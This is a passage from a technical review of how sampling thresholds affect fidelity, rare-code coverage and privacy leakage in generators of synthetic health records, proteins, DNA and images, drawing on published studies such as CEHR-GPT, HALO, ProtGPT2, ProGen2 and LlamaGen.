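The hardest comparison uses five prediction tasks, such as whether a patient with heart failure returns to hospital within 30 days. For each dataset, Pang and colleagues trained a simple prediction model on 85% of the relevant patients and tested it on the other 15%. Their main score is the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. A score of 50 is no better than guessing. Because they trained and tested on the same kind of data, the aim is a score close to the one for real patients, and a higher score is a fault. The results for heart-failure readmission were:

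| | Real | p = 0.95 | p = 1 | k = 100 | k = 200 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients readmitted | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 30.7% | 29.3% | 26.5% |
| Area under the curve | 65.7 | 69.2 | 52.4 | 68.1 | 54.0 | 61.1 |

With full sampling, about the right share of synthetic patients returned to hospital, but their earlier history hardly predicted which ones. Predictability fell even more for bypass surgery in patients with coronary artery disease, where the score dropped from 88.4 on real data to 52.9 on synthetic data.

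A strict threshold can cause the opposite fault, making artificial patients easier to predict than real ones. In a task predicting hospital admission over two years, k = 100 halved the share of patients admitted, from 5.6% to 2.8%, and raised the score from 75.3 to 87.0.

Pang and colleagues combined the errors into one distance. It puts half the weight on the relative error in how common the outcome is, a quarter on the area under the curve, and a quarter on a similar score that concentrates on patients who had the outcome. Applying their formula to their published figures gives the following distances, where lower is better.

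| Task | p = 0.95 | p = 1 | k = 100 | k = 200 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure readmission | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Hospital admission | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Readmission with chronic lung disease | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Stroke with atrial fibrillation | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Bypass surgery | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
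| Average | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 beat full sampling on all five tasks, which is fair evidence that a mild cut-off helps. The choice between p = 0.95 and k = 300 is much less clear, because the table of prediction scores has no error ranges and some of the differences look like noise. In the readmission task, for example, the area under the curve falls from 68.1 to 54.0 and then rises to 61.1 as k increases from 100 to 300, which is hard to explain as an effect of the threshold.

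The exception is bypass surgery, where k = 100 came closest by a wide margin. Pang and colleagues don't explain why. They propose publishing several versions of the data with their scores so that researchers can choose the one that suits their question, but each extra version would give an attacker another million samples to search.

Pang and colleagues' artificial data also had too many common events: 78% of the artificial patients had at least one outpatient visit, compared with 73% of the real ones. They treat this as a bias of the model and suggest correcting it during training. A sampling threshold also favours common events, since it moves probability from rare tokens to common ones. Comparing the share of patients with an outpatient visit across the six datasets would show how much of the excess comes from the threshold.

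The record format mattered at least as much as the threshold. Pang and colleagues trained three more models on simpler formats and sampled from them all at p = 0.95. These models matched the frequencies of single codes slightly better than CEHR-GPT. But two of them used formats that did not record the days that pass during a hospital stay. In data from those two, every heart-failure patient in the study group returned to hospital within 30 days, an error that no choice of k or p could have fixed.

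### Pooling many settings

Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing a threshold in *CEHR-XGPT*, the successor to CEHR-GPT. They trained a larger model on about 2.6 million patients, generated data with many combinations of k, p, temperature and other settings, and pooled the results into 3.7 million artificial patients. They also used a better test, training the prediction model on artificial patients and evaluating its predictions on real ones.

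| Task | Trained on real data | Trained on synthetic data | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure readmission | 64.1 | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| Hospital admission | 76.2 | 76.2 | 77.7 |
| Stroke with atrial fibrillation | 70.5 | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Bypass surgery | 84.8 | 82.9 | 85.0 |

Training on synthetic patient records alone lowered the area under the curve by at most 2.5 points, and adding them to the real data raised it slightly.

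The pooled data also preserved a fairly rare disease, with HIV in about 0.7% of artificial patients and 0.8% of real ones. Among these patients, the most common HIV drug, emtricitabine, appeared in 35.8% of artificial patients and 39.5% of real ones, while lopinavir, the least common of the 15 drugs compared, appeared in 2.7% and 5.2%. Outside this example, Pang and colleagues found that rare codes tended to appear too often, whereas a cut-off usually makes them too rare. Because the pool mixes many thresholds, it is impossible to tell which of them produced either result.

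### Keeping the rare codes

*Synthesize Extremely High-dimensional Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Hierarchical Autoregressive Language Model* (Theodorou, Xiao and Sun, 2023) presents HALO, a generator that uses no cut-off. It treats a visit as a long list of yes-or-no questions, one for each medical code. For each code in turn, the model computes a probability from the patient's earlier visits and the answers already drawn for this visit, and the program then draws yes or no. HALO does not rank the codes against each other, so there is no ranked list for top-k or nucleus sampling to cut. If the model gives a code a probability of 0.1% at every visit, that code will appear in about one visit in a thousand.

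Theodorou and colleagues tested whether synthetic records can help classifiers detect uncommon conditions. A classifier trained on 50,000 patients without cancer and only 1,000 with it was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding 49,000 synthetic cancer patients from HALO raised accuracy to 93.1%, close to the 95.1% reached by adding real ones. The researchers warn that some generated records may make no clinical sense, and recommend checking them against medical rules afterwards. These checks take the place of a sampling cut-off and have the advantage of using medical knowledge instead of the model's own probabilities.

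Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (EHR stands for electronic health record), compared HALO with two generators that do use cut-offs. One, PromptEHR, generates a patient's codes from their age and sex. The other is a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on diagnosis codes. The researchers counted how many of the 6,955 different codes in the real training data, which came from intensive-care patients, appeared in about 10,000 artificial patients from each generator.

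| Generator | Cut-off | Different codes | Share of the real codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | None | 3,849 | 55.3% |
| Small GPT-2 | p = 0.95 and k = 50 | 2,244 | 32.3% |
| PromptEHR | p = 0.95 | 1,772 | 25.5% |

The shares understate the code coverage of all three generators, because the real data covers 45,517 patients. A code that only one real patient has would appear in a random 10,000 of those patients about 22% of the time. The gap between HALO and the others is still large and in the expected direction for a cut-off, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the threshold.

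PromptEHR shows how another setting can outweigh the sampling threshold. Jiang and colleagues switched off top-k for it to keep rare codes available, yet it produced the fewest different codes of the three. A likely reason is a correction they added to make the overall frequencies match. It adds twice the logarithm of each code's frequency in the training data to its raw score, which multiplies the code's probability by the square of its frequency. If the model gives two codes the same probability for a patient, and one is ten times rarer in the training data, the correction makes the rarer one a hundred times less likely than the other. The nucleus cut then removes many of the codes that the correction has made less likely.

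### Privacy tests at a single threshold

Pang and colleagues ran four privacy tests on CEHR-GPT. They held out 11,066 patients, retrained the model on the rest and generated a million synthetic patients at p = 0.95.

| Test | What it measures | Result | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether an attacker can tell training patients from others | Accuracy 0.4997, F1 0.127 | F1 below 0.333 |
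| Attribute inference | How well the most similar artificial patient predicts a real patient's less common conditions | F1 0.027 | 0.042 when using another real patient |
| Identity disclosure | The risk that an artificial record matches an identifiable person and reveals something new | 0.002 | Below 0.09 |
| Nearest neighbour | Whether artificial patients are closer to training patients than to held-out ones | −0.0011 | Below 0.03 |

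For the membership test, Pang and colleagues took 10,000 training patients and 10,000 held-out ones, and flagged anyone whose distance from the nearest synthetic patient was below 5. An accuracy of 0.4997 is about what guessing would give. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged patients who were in the training data, with recall, the share of training patients who were flagged.

The F1 of 0.127 is less reassuring than it looks because the attack flagged only about 7% of the patients. Even if every flagged patient had been in the training data, which would be a serious leak, the F1 would have been about 0.25, still below the limit of 0.333.

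All four tests used p = 0.95, so they do not show how leakage changes with the threshold. The average training record has 148 tokens, and the model generates 144 of them. In theory, by the formula for whole sequences, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 could make such a record up to 1,600 times as likely as under full sampling. A record with a chance of one in 100 million per sample would then appear about 16 times in a million artificial patients instead of almost never. The true increase is probably much smaller, because the nucleus usually holds more than 95% of the probability, and the same cut-off would make many unusual records impossible to reproduce. Only tests at several thresholds could show which effect is larger.

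The privacy table in the CEHR-XGPT paper lists four scores identical to those in the CEHR-GPT paper, although the model, training data and sampling settings had all changed. The scores are probably carried over from the earlier paper, and either way they add no evidence about pooled sampling.

### Four tests with the same name

Other generators have similar membership results, but the tests differ. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compares the methods of four papers. The fourth generator, RawMed, uses the raw rows of hospital tables.

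| Generator | What the test compares | Whom it flags as a training patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | How predictable the record is to a second model, trained on the artificial data | Whoever a trained classifier picks | Area under the curve 0.505 |
| HALO | Codes that differ from the nearest artificial record, visit by visit | The closest half | Accuracy 0.501 and 0.492 |
| CEHR-GPT | Age, sex, race and the set of codes, ignoring order and dates | Anyone closer than 5 | Accuracy 0.4997 |
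| RawMed | Tokens at matching positions | Anyone closer than an unreported limit | Accuracy 0.498 and 0.497 |

HALO and RawMed each have two results because HALO was tested on outpatient and inpatient data, and RawMed on two hospital datasets. In the CEHR-GPT test, a mismatch in sex and race alone accounts for 4 of the 5 units of distance allowed. An attack that discards the order and timing of events also loses most of the information that would make a copied history recognisable.

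Stibbe and colleagues also object to averages because an attack can do badly overall and still identify a few unusual patients with confidence. If an attacker recognises 10 of the 10,000 training patients with certainty and guesses about everyone else, the expected accuracy is 0.50025. In the CEHR-GPT test, accuracy varied by about 0.0008 between repeated runs, which would make this leak undetectable despite its importance to the ten patients.

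Some of the published averages are also slightly above chance. Theodorou and colleagues ran a second attack on HALO that uses the probability the model assigns to each record. Its accuracy on 200,000 outpatient records was 0.509. They describe this as similar to guessing, but with so many records, chance alone would move the figure by only about 0.001. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the membership attack on the small GPT-2 reached 0.529, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Both leaks are probably real, though small on average.

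Rare codes seem to account for some of the risk. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with progressively more rare codes, the membership attack became more accurate for nearly all the generators. A rare diagnosis narrows down who a record could belong to. The codes that a loose threshold keeps to preserve distributional fidelity are therefore also the most likely to identify a patient.

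### Memorising a patient or knowing some medicine

Researchers can look for leaks that affect individuals by giving a model part of a real patient's history and seeing what it adds. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) did this with EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. They removed all codes for a sensitive condition from the prompt, sampled many continuations, and flagged the patient if the condition reappeared in more than 30% of them.

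When the prompt contained only the patient's age, the test flagged nobody. For substance abuse, it flagged 49 patients given the first 10 codes of their records and 162 given the first 50. About 58% of those 162 had the condition, compared with 6.7% of all patients. For mental health conditions, the number flagged rose from 8 to 202. An attacker who knows much of a patient's history can therefore sometimes learn something sensitive.

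A model that had memorised no patients could produce the same pattern, though, because a longer history gives better evidence for a prediction. In one case, the prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also suspect. Another prompt described a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department after several falls and went home soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations, although the prompt contained no obvious sign of it.

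Tonekaboni and colleagues try to distinguish memorisation from general patterns by changing a personal detail and running the test again. If a small change in age makes the model stop predicting the diagnosis, it has probably memorised that patient. In the two cases they show in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction held for patients of similar ages, which suggests the model learned general patterns. But age is the only personal detail the model uses, and it also affects medical risk, so a changed prediction could reflect either memorisation or a difference in risk.

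They also measured how closely whole continuations resembled the patients' real ones. The closest matches were short records made up mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results. A high similarity score can therefore come from the least revealing records, much as a short, predictable phrase can look memorised in text. They did not vary the sampling threshold, so their results provide little evidence about its effect. The threshold would matter because the test counts sampled continuations, and a cut-off can raise a condition's frequency from below 30% to above it, or remove the condition entirely.

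### Planting random labels

Stibbe and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding a randomly assigned label, A or B, to the end of every patient's history, with equal numbers of each. Medical knowledge cannot predict these labels, so a model that names its training patients' labels more accurately than chance must have memorised something about those patients.

For each patient, they compare the model's raw scores for the two labels and turn them into a probability π for the correct one. The memorisation score is

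$$\mu = 2\pi - 1$$

which is 1 if the model is certain of the right label, 0 if it has no preference and −1 if it is certain of the wrong one.

One experiment deliberately overfitted a model with 49.5 million parameters by training it for 10,000 steps on only 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV. The average score was 0.969 for those patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others. The model often made confident predictions for the unseen patients too, but these were wrong as often as they were right. The average therefore has to be near zero to rule out memorisation, and confidence alone does not prove that a model has memorised its training data.

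They then checked whether the same model would reproduce medical events. They gave it part of a patient's real history and used greedy decoding to fill in tokens 401 to 500. For training patients, the share of correct tokens approached 100% as the prompt grew longer. For unseen patients it stayed low and rose only slightly.

This shows that the method detects heavy memorisation. It does not show how much a normally trained generator memorises, and Stibbe and colleagues do not claim that it does. Nearly all the training patients had scores close to the maximum, so the experiment also could not show whether patients with higher scores are easier to reconstruct.

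The label score is computed from the model's raw scores, so it does not depend on the k or p used to generate data. It therefore measures memorisation but not what the model would release at a particular threshold. A hospital could measure that by calculating the extraction probability of real continuations at each threshold it is considering, for both training and held-out patients. It would need to do this with a model trained on its full set of patients, because a model as overfitted as this one could generate the records at almost any threshold.

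## Protein, DNA and image generators

A threshold tuned on thousands of medical codes is a poor guide for a generator with a different set of tokens. DNA has four letters and proteins use 20 amino acids, while an image model may choose among 16,384 codes for each small patch of an image. The tokens that a given k or p removes depend on how many there are and how evenly the model spreads its probability over them.

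### Four letters or thousands of codes

The smallest total probability that top-k sampling can keep is k divided by the vocabulary size. The table gives this minimum for four vocabularies, the last two of which belong to LlamaGen, an image model, and ProtGPT2, a protein model.

| Token set | Tokens | k = 4 | k = 40 | k = 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA letters | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amino acids | 20 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
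| Image codes (LlamaGen) | 16,384 | 0.02% | 0.24% | 5.8% |
| Protein fragments (ProtGPT2) | 50,256 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 1.9% |

Top-k sampling affects a DNA generator with single-letter tokens only when k is 1, 2 or 3. Setting k = 1 makes it greedy, k = 2 discards two letters at every step, and k = 3 discards one, even if that letter has a probability of 24%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 discards a letter only if its probability is 10% or less. If the model gives the four letters 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%, every p above 0.81 keeps all four, so p = 0.85 and p = 1 have the same effect at that step. If the model gives one letter a probability of at least 90%, p = 0.9 keeps only that letter. On a small alphabet, a typical nucleus threshold therefore affects only positions where the model is confident.

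Smaller tokens also mean more sampling steps, so the losses compound more. A protein of 300 amino acids takes 900 DNA letters, 300 amino-acid tokens or about 75 ProtGPT2 tokens, which average four amino acids each. If a cut-off retained 97% of the probability at every step, the share of fully sampled sequences with every token inside the cut-off would be about 10% with ProtGPT2's tokens, 0.01% with single amino acids and one in 800 billion with DNA letters. The same p can therefore be mild for one model and severe for another, even for the same protein.

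The effect of rules against repetition also depends on the token set. One common rule forbids the model to produce the same short run of tokens twice. If the run is two tokens long, a DNA generator can produce at most 17 letters, because four letters form only 16 different pairs. Another rule, the repetition penalty, lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. In a protein generator with 20 amino acids, the penalty soon applies to nearly all of them.

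### Why ProtGPT2 uses k = 950

Ferruz, Schmidt and Höcker (2022), in *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design*, trained a model with 738 million parameters on about 45 million natural protein sequences. To choose its sampling settings, they varied k from 250 to 1,000, p from 0.7 to 1 and the repetition penalty from 1.1 to 3. They generated 100 sequences per setting and compared the frequencies of the seven most common amino acids with those in natural proteins. Greedy decoding and beam search gave repetitive sequences, and small values of k gave unnatural frequencies. The closest matches to natural proteins came from k above 800, and they chose k = 950 with a repetition penalty of 1.2, a temperature of 1 and no nucleus sampling.

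A k of 950 would be very loose for English text, but it is less so for ProtGPT2, whose tokens are fragments of several amino acids. If five or six amino acids are plausible at each of four positions, there are roughly 600 to 1,300 plausible fragments.

The test was weak because a program that drew each amino acid independently, at its natural frequency, would pass it perfectly without capturing anything else about proteins. Subramanian, Martinez and Thomson (2025) built such a program as a control in *Pretrained protein language models choose between sequence novelty and structural completeness*. They could match the predicted structure of only 6.1% of its sequences to a known fold (a general shape that many proteins share), compared with 32.7% for ProtGPT2 at k = 950. The sweep by Ferruz and colleagues also stopped at k = 1,000, just above the best values, so it could not show whether a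 larger k would have done better.

### Novelty and structure at 30 settings

Subramanian and colleagues extended the sweep by combining five values of k, from 600 to 4,000, with six temperatures, from 0.8 to 5. They kept p at 1 and the repetition penalty at 1.2. At each of the 30 settings they generated 100,000 sequences, cut them to at most 100 amino acids and predicted their structures with ESMFold. They compared each structure with a catalogue of 1,579 natural folds. When a structure matched a fold, they searched about 50 million representative natural proteins for a relative of its sequence.

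The table shows the smallest and largest values of k. The last column is the product of the previous two and gives the share of all sequences that have a recognisable fold but no relative that the search could find.

| k | T | Different folds | Recognisable fold | Of these, no relative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.8 | 658 | 34.7% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| 600 | 1 | 635 | 33.6% | 54.5% | 18.3% |
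| 600 | 2 | 606 | 28.2% | 79.7% | 22.5% |
| 600 | 5 | 513 | 16.0% | 91.2% | 14.6% |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 662 | 33.4% | 51.0% | 17.0% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 644 | 29.8% | 65.0% | 19.4% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 540 | 21.2% | 96.8% | 20.5% |
| 4,000 | 5 | 442 | 14.5% | 99.8% | 14.5% |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that looser sampling produces more novel sequences but less structural variety. At T = 1, though, raising k from 600 to 4,000 barely changed the number of folds, which varied between 634 and 668 without a trend. The share of sequences without a relative rose by about 10 points. The loss of folds came mainly from temperature, and a larger k made it worse.

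At all 30 settings, between 14% and 23% of the sequences combined a recognisable fold with no known relative (last column). Looser sampling raised the proportion of novel proteins largely because it produced fewer with known relatives. With k = 4,000, raising T from 0.8 to 2 cut the share of sequences with both a recognisable fold and a known relative from 16.4% to 0.7%, while the share with a fold and no relative rose only from 17.0% to 20.5%.

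The number of folds fell partly because a setting that yields half as many recognisable structures has fewer chances to include a rare fold. The mix of folds also changed. At loose settings, most of the recognisable structures were bundles of helices, which are among the simplest protein shapes. ProtGPT2 favoured these even at its default settings, where it produced 42% of the folds in the catalogue. All these structures are predictions, and nobody made the generated proteins in a laboratory. On 122 designed proteins whose real structures were known, ESMFold's median error was 0.92 ångströms, about the width of an atom.

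### Relatives and copies

Natural proteins in a family share a common ancestor, so a newly generated member will resemble its relatives even if the model has copied nothing. A memorised protein would instead contain a long stretch nearly identical to one training sequence, closer than family resemblance can explain.

Ferruz and colleagues looked for both kinds of similarity, but only at k = 950. They compared 10,000 ProtGPT2 sequences with a large protein database and found that 93% had a match close enough to suggest a relationship, compared with 96% of natural proteins and 7% of random sequences. Of the ProtGPT2 sequences, 365 had a match that was more than 90% identical, but all of those matches were shorter than 15 amino acids. Of the natural proteins, 760 had a match that was more than 90% identical, and many of those matches were much longer. This is good evidence that ProtGPT2 rarely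 copies long stretches when it generates without a prompt at k = 950. It is weaker evidence about prompted generation, which retrieves memorised text far more easily.

The two studies of ProtGPT2 used the same k, temperature and penalty but reported seemingly contradictory results. Subramanian and colleagues found no relative for 58% of the sequences that had a recognisable fold. However, the studies used different search tools, databases and sequence lengths. Ferruz and colleagues' tool builds a statistical profile from a family of proteins, which lets it detect much more distant relatives. "No known relative" therefore means only that a particular search found none, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing settings within one study.

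Subramanian and colleagues measured how related the generated sequences were to other proteins at different thresholds. A fall in the share of generated sequences with a relative shows that the output is moving away from natural protein families, but it doesn't show whether the model was reproducing individual training proteins at the tighter settings.

Separating ancestry from copying is even harder for DNA. There are about 1.07 billion possible 15-letter strings, so a collection of several billion letters will contain most of them by chance. A 50-letter match is almost never chance, but related species inherit much longer identical stretches. Anyone testing a DNA generator such as Evo for memorisation would need the genome of a close relative that the developers left out of the training data. If the output matched the training genome no better than the omitted one, shared ancestry would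 be enough to explain the similarity.

### ProGen2 and the direction of the effect

ProGen2 is a family of protein models with up to 6.4 billion parameters. It processes proteins one amino acid at a time, so it has few options at each step, but its predictions are still uncertain. The largest model had a perplexity of 9.9 on held-out proteins, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among ten amino acids. If the probability were spread that evenly, a nucleus with p = 0.5 would discard half of the reasonable options.

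In *ProGen2*, Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues (2022) sampled the largest model at 20 combinations of temperature (0.2 to 1) and p (0.5 to 1). For each of the 5,000 resulting sequences, they predicted a structure with AlphaFold2 and found the most similar natural structure. The median prediction confidence was 73.7 out of 100, and the median structural similarity was 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because these medians pool all the settings, they don't measure the effect of any one threshold.

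The researchers compared thresholds for a version they trained further on a million proteins sharing one general architecture. They generated 20,000 sequences, half after one pass through this data and half after two. Raising the temperature or p made the sequences less similar to the training proteins. Lower values produced structures closer to known ones, the same trend seen with ProtGPT2.

A second pass through the data made the output more similar to natural sequences. The model may have learned the family's common features better, or it may have begun to memorise individual sequences from it. Average similarity cannot distinguish the two, but a comparison with withheld proteins, like the one described above for DNA, could. Nijkamp and colleagues limited the extra training to two passes to avoid overfitting.

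Nijkamp and colleagues also trained a separate model on 554 million antibody sequences and sampled it in the same way. A lower p again brought the output closer to the training data, but a lower temperature moved it further away. They give no reason, but one possibility is that very low temperatures produce the model's most probable sequences, which need not be typical, much as the most likely continuations of a text are repetitive. Looser settings also produced antibodies that computer predictions rated as more soluble and less prone to clumping.

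The antibody model also shows how a common pattern can look like copying. More than half of its training sequences lack 15 or more amino acids at the start because of how laboratories read them, and the model reproduced this defect. When the researchers began each sequence with three amino acids that often open human antibodies, the model generated complete sequences. These were much more similar to the training data, probably because the restored opening varies little between antibodies.

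### Repetition in protein models

Protein models often generate repetitive sequences. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this failure, a short motif that recurs, as in AGAGAG, and a long run of one amino acid, as in AAAAAA. Some healthy proteins contain ordered repeats, so repetition is not always an error, but long uncontrolled repeats can make a protein misfold. An overlong run of one amino acid causes Huntington's disease.

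Zhang and colleagues score a sequence's variety by averaging three quantities, each between 0 and 1: the entropy of its amino acids, the share of its two- and three-letter stretches that are distinct, and the share of the sequence outside runs of four or more identical amino acids. From their published averages, ProtGPT2's output scores about 0.72, and three collections of natural proteins score between 0.90 and 0.93.

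A gap in the score can reflect a difference in protein length, because there are only 400 possible pairs of amino acids. In a protein of 1,000 amino acids, whether natural or generated, at most 40% of the pairs can be distinct. Even so, ProtGPT2's amino acids were less evenly distributed than those of natural proteins, which length alone is unlikely to explain.

They then tested whether ordinary decoding rules help. The structure score in the table averages two confidence measures from structure prediction. Higher is better in every column. "From an opening" means the model received the first 10% of a natural protein.

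| Rule | Variety, from scratch | Structure, from scratch | Variety, from an opening | Structure, from an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ProtGPT2 | 0.728 | 0.621 | 0.836 | 0.704 |
| Nucleus | 0.714 | 0.608 | 0.827 | 0.710 |
| Temperature | 0.756 | 0.612 | 0.847 | 0.700 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.780 | 0.622 | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Steering | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.743 |

Nucleus sampling seems to make repetition slightly worse, but the difference is probably noise. Zhang and colleagues tried values of p from 0.80 to 1.00 and reported the one that best balanced the two scores. Since p = 1.00 is the unmodified model, the reported setting should be worse than that model only through random variation between runs. No setting in that range seems to have helped much.

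Steering, the paper's own method, changes the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. It calculates the average difference between the activations for repetitive and varied proteins with similar structure scores, then adds that difference at one layer during generation. It was the only method that clearly improved both scores. This fits the general limit on cut-offs, which always keep the letter the model ranks first, even if that letter continues a loop.

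Two choices in the experiment may have made the unmodified model look worse than it is. The researchers forced every sequence to a preset length, so the model had to keep generating where it might have stopped. They also gave no value of k in their list of default settings for ProtGPT2, although Ferruz and colleagues had found that small values of k distort the output.

### How image models use a threshold

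Autoregressive image models first turn a picture into tokens. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LlamaGen, in which a separate network divides a 256 by 256 pixel picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and replaces each patch with the nearest of 16,384 codes. The model generates the 256 codes row by row, and the network turns them back into pixels.

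Researchers usually judge the results with two scores. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, runs real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the mean (μ) and covariance (Σ) of the features it extracts from each set:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here r stands for real and g for generated, and a lower FID is better. Missing variety shrinks the generated covariance and worsens FID, so FID measures distributional fidelity. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier is confident about what each picture shows and the set as a whole covers many categories. *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction* (2025) treats it as a sign of both quality and diversity. In the standard test, however, the model receives the category as its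 prompt, so the set covers the categories anyway. The score then mostly measures how recognisable the pictures are, and it would not fall if a model drew the same clear picture of a cat every time it was prompted for one.

FID and the Inception Score favour different thresholds. Sun and colleagues varied k for a LlamaGen model with 343 million parameters, and very small values worsened both scores. As k grew further, FID kept improving while the Inception Score fell, and changing p or the temperature had similar effects. They kept all 16,384 codes by default because they chose FID as their main measure, whereas the Inception Score would have led them to use a cut-off. *Improving Autoregressive Image Generation through Coarse-to-Fine Token Prediction* (2025), which builds on LlamaGen, also uses no top-k limit and raises the temperature to 1.1.

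Keeping every code does not mean that these models use full sampling, because they also apply classifier-free guidance. At each step the model computes one set of raw scores with the category ($\ell_c$) and one without it ($\ell_u$), and combines them:

$$\ell = \ell_u + s(\ell_c - \ell_u)$$

With s = 2, each code's probability becomes proportional to the square of its probability given the category, divided by its probability without one. Suppose two codes each have a probability of 2% in pictures of cats, but one has 1% in pictures generally and the other 4%. Guidance makes the first code four times as likely as the second. It thus favours what is distinctive about a category and reduces variety without excluding any code. For the largest LlamaGen model, the effect was as follows:

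| Guidance (s) | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 2.18 | 263.3 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 1.75 | 2.32 | 280.1 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2.00 | 2.81 | 311.6 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Stronger guidance raised precision and lowered recall, as a stricter cut-off does in text. This may be why image models can work without a cut-off.

### Codes that the model can swap

Image codes are also used more evenly than text tokens. In *Elucidating the design space of language models for image generation*, Liu, Hao and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence of overall token frequencies from a uniform distribution, and found 0.24 for a set of 65,536 image codes and 3.25 for web text. They argue that a model can therefore predict image codes less precisely without spoiling the picture. These frequencies cover the whole dataset, though, and a code that is common overall can still be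 nearly certain or nearly impossible at a particular position.

The size of the code set can also mislead, because some models use only a fraction of their codes. Liu and colleagues found that VQGAN, an earlier design, used only about 1,000 of its 16,384 codes, while Sun and colleagues report that LlamaGen used 97% of a set the same size. A k of 1,000 could therefore remove almost nothing from a model with VQGAN's codes and a great deal from LlamaGen.

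Liu and colleagues split each code into two halves and had the model predict each half from a shorter list. The k that gave the best FID was the whole list for sets of 65,536 and 1,024 codes, 2,800 for a set of 4,096, and 210 for a set of 256. These values are all at least 68% of the list, far looser than the values people use for text.

In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, rejection sampling, which generates extra pictures and discards some, lowered the FID of a VQGAN model with 1.4 billion parameters from 15.78 to 5.20 and raised its Inception Score from 74.3 to 280.3. Rejection sampling filters finished pictures, whereas top-k and nucleus sampling filter the options for one patch at a time.

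### Training images that models reproduce

Image models memorise some of their training pictures. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) recovered 698 training pictures from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. All three models were trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about a million labelled photographs.

In the attack, the researchers first gave each model the tokens of every training picture and used the number it predicted correctly to pick five candidates in each of 1,000 categories. They then gave the model the opening tokens of each candidate, let it generate the rest, and counted the resulting picture as a copy if a similarity score reached 0.75. The same procedure recovered no pictures from a set the models had not seen, so the matches are unlikely to come from common patterns such as similar backgrounds. The recovered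 pictures often had unusual backgrounds or awkward crops, and five of them came from both VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL.

None of the copies matched the original token for token. The models could still reproduce the picture because different codes can stand for nearly identical patches. An extraction probability based on exact tokens, the standard tool for text, would have missed all of these copies. As with near copies of text, a cut-off that removes one of the original codes may only make the model sample a similar one.

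The attack used only greedy decoding without guidance on VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL, so the counts don't show how many copies would appear at the loose settings people use to make pictures. Exact copies would be extremely rare at those settings. Even if every correct code had a probability of 90%, the chance of drawing 200 of them in a row would be less than one in a billion. Near copies could be much more common, and measuring them would require repeating the attack at several thresholds and comparing pictures instead of codes. MAR-H has no such threshold because its tokens are continuous numbers, so there is no ranked list to cut.

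Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested membership inference. With false alarms limited to 1%, their attack identified 94.57% of training pictures for VAR-d30, 49.80% for RAR-XXL and 3.40% for MAR-H. It identified far fewer for smaller models, including 3.05% for the smallest VAR model. For VAR and RAR, the attack compares the probabilities the model gives to a picture's codes with and without its category, so a cut-off gives no more protection here than it does for text. As a defence, the researchers added random noise to the models' raw scores, but for VAR and RAR this reduced the leak only by making the pictures substantially worse.
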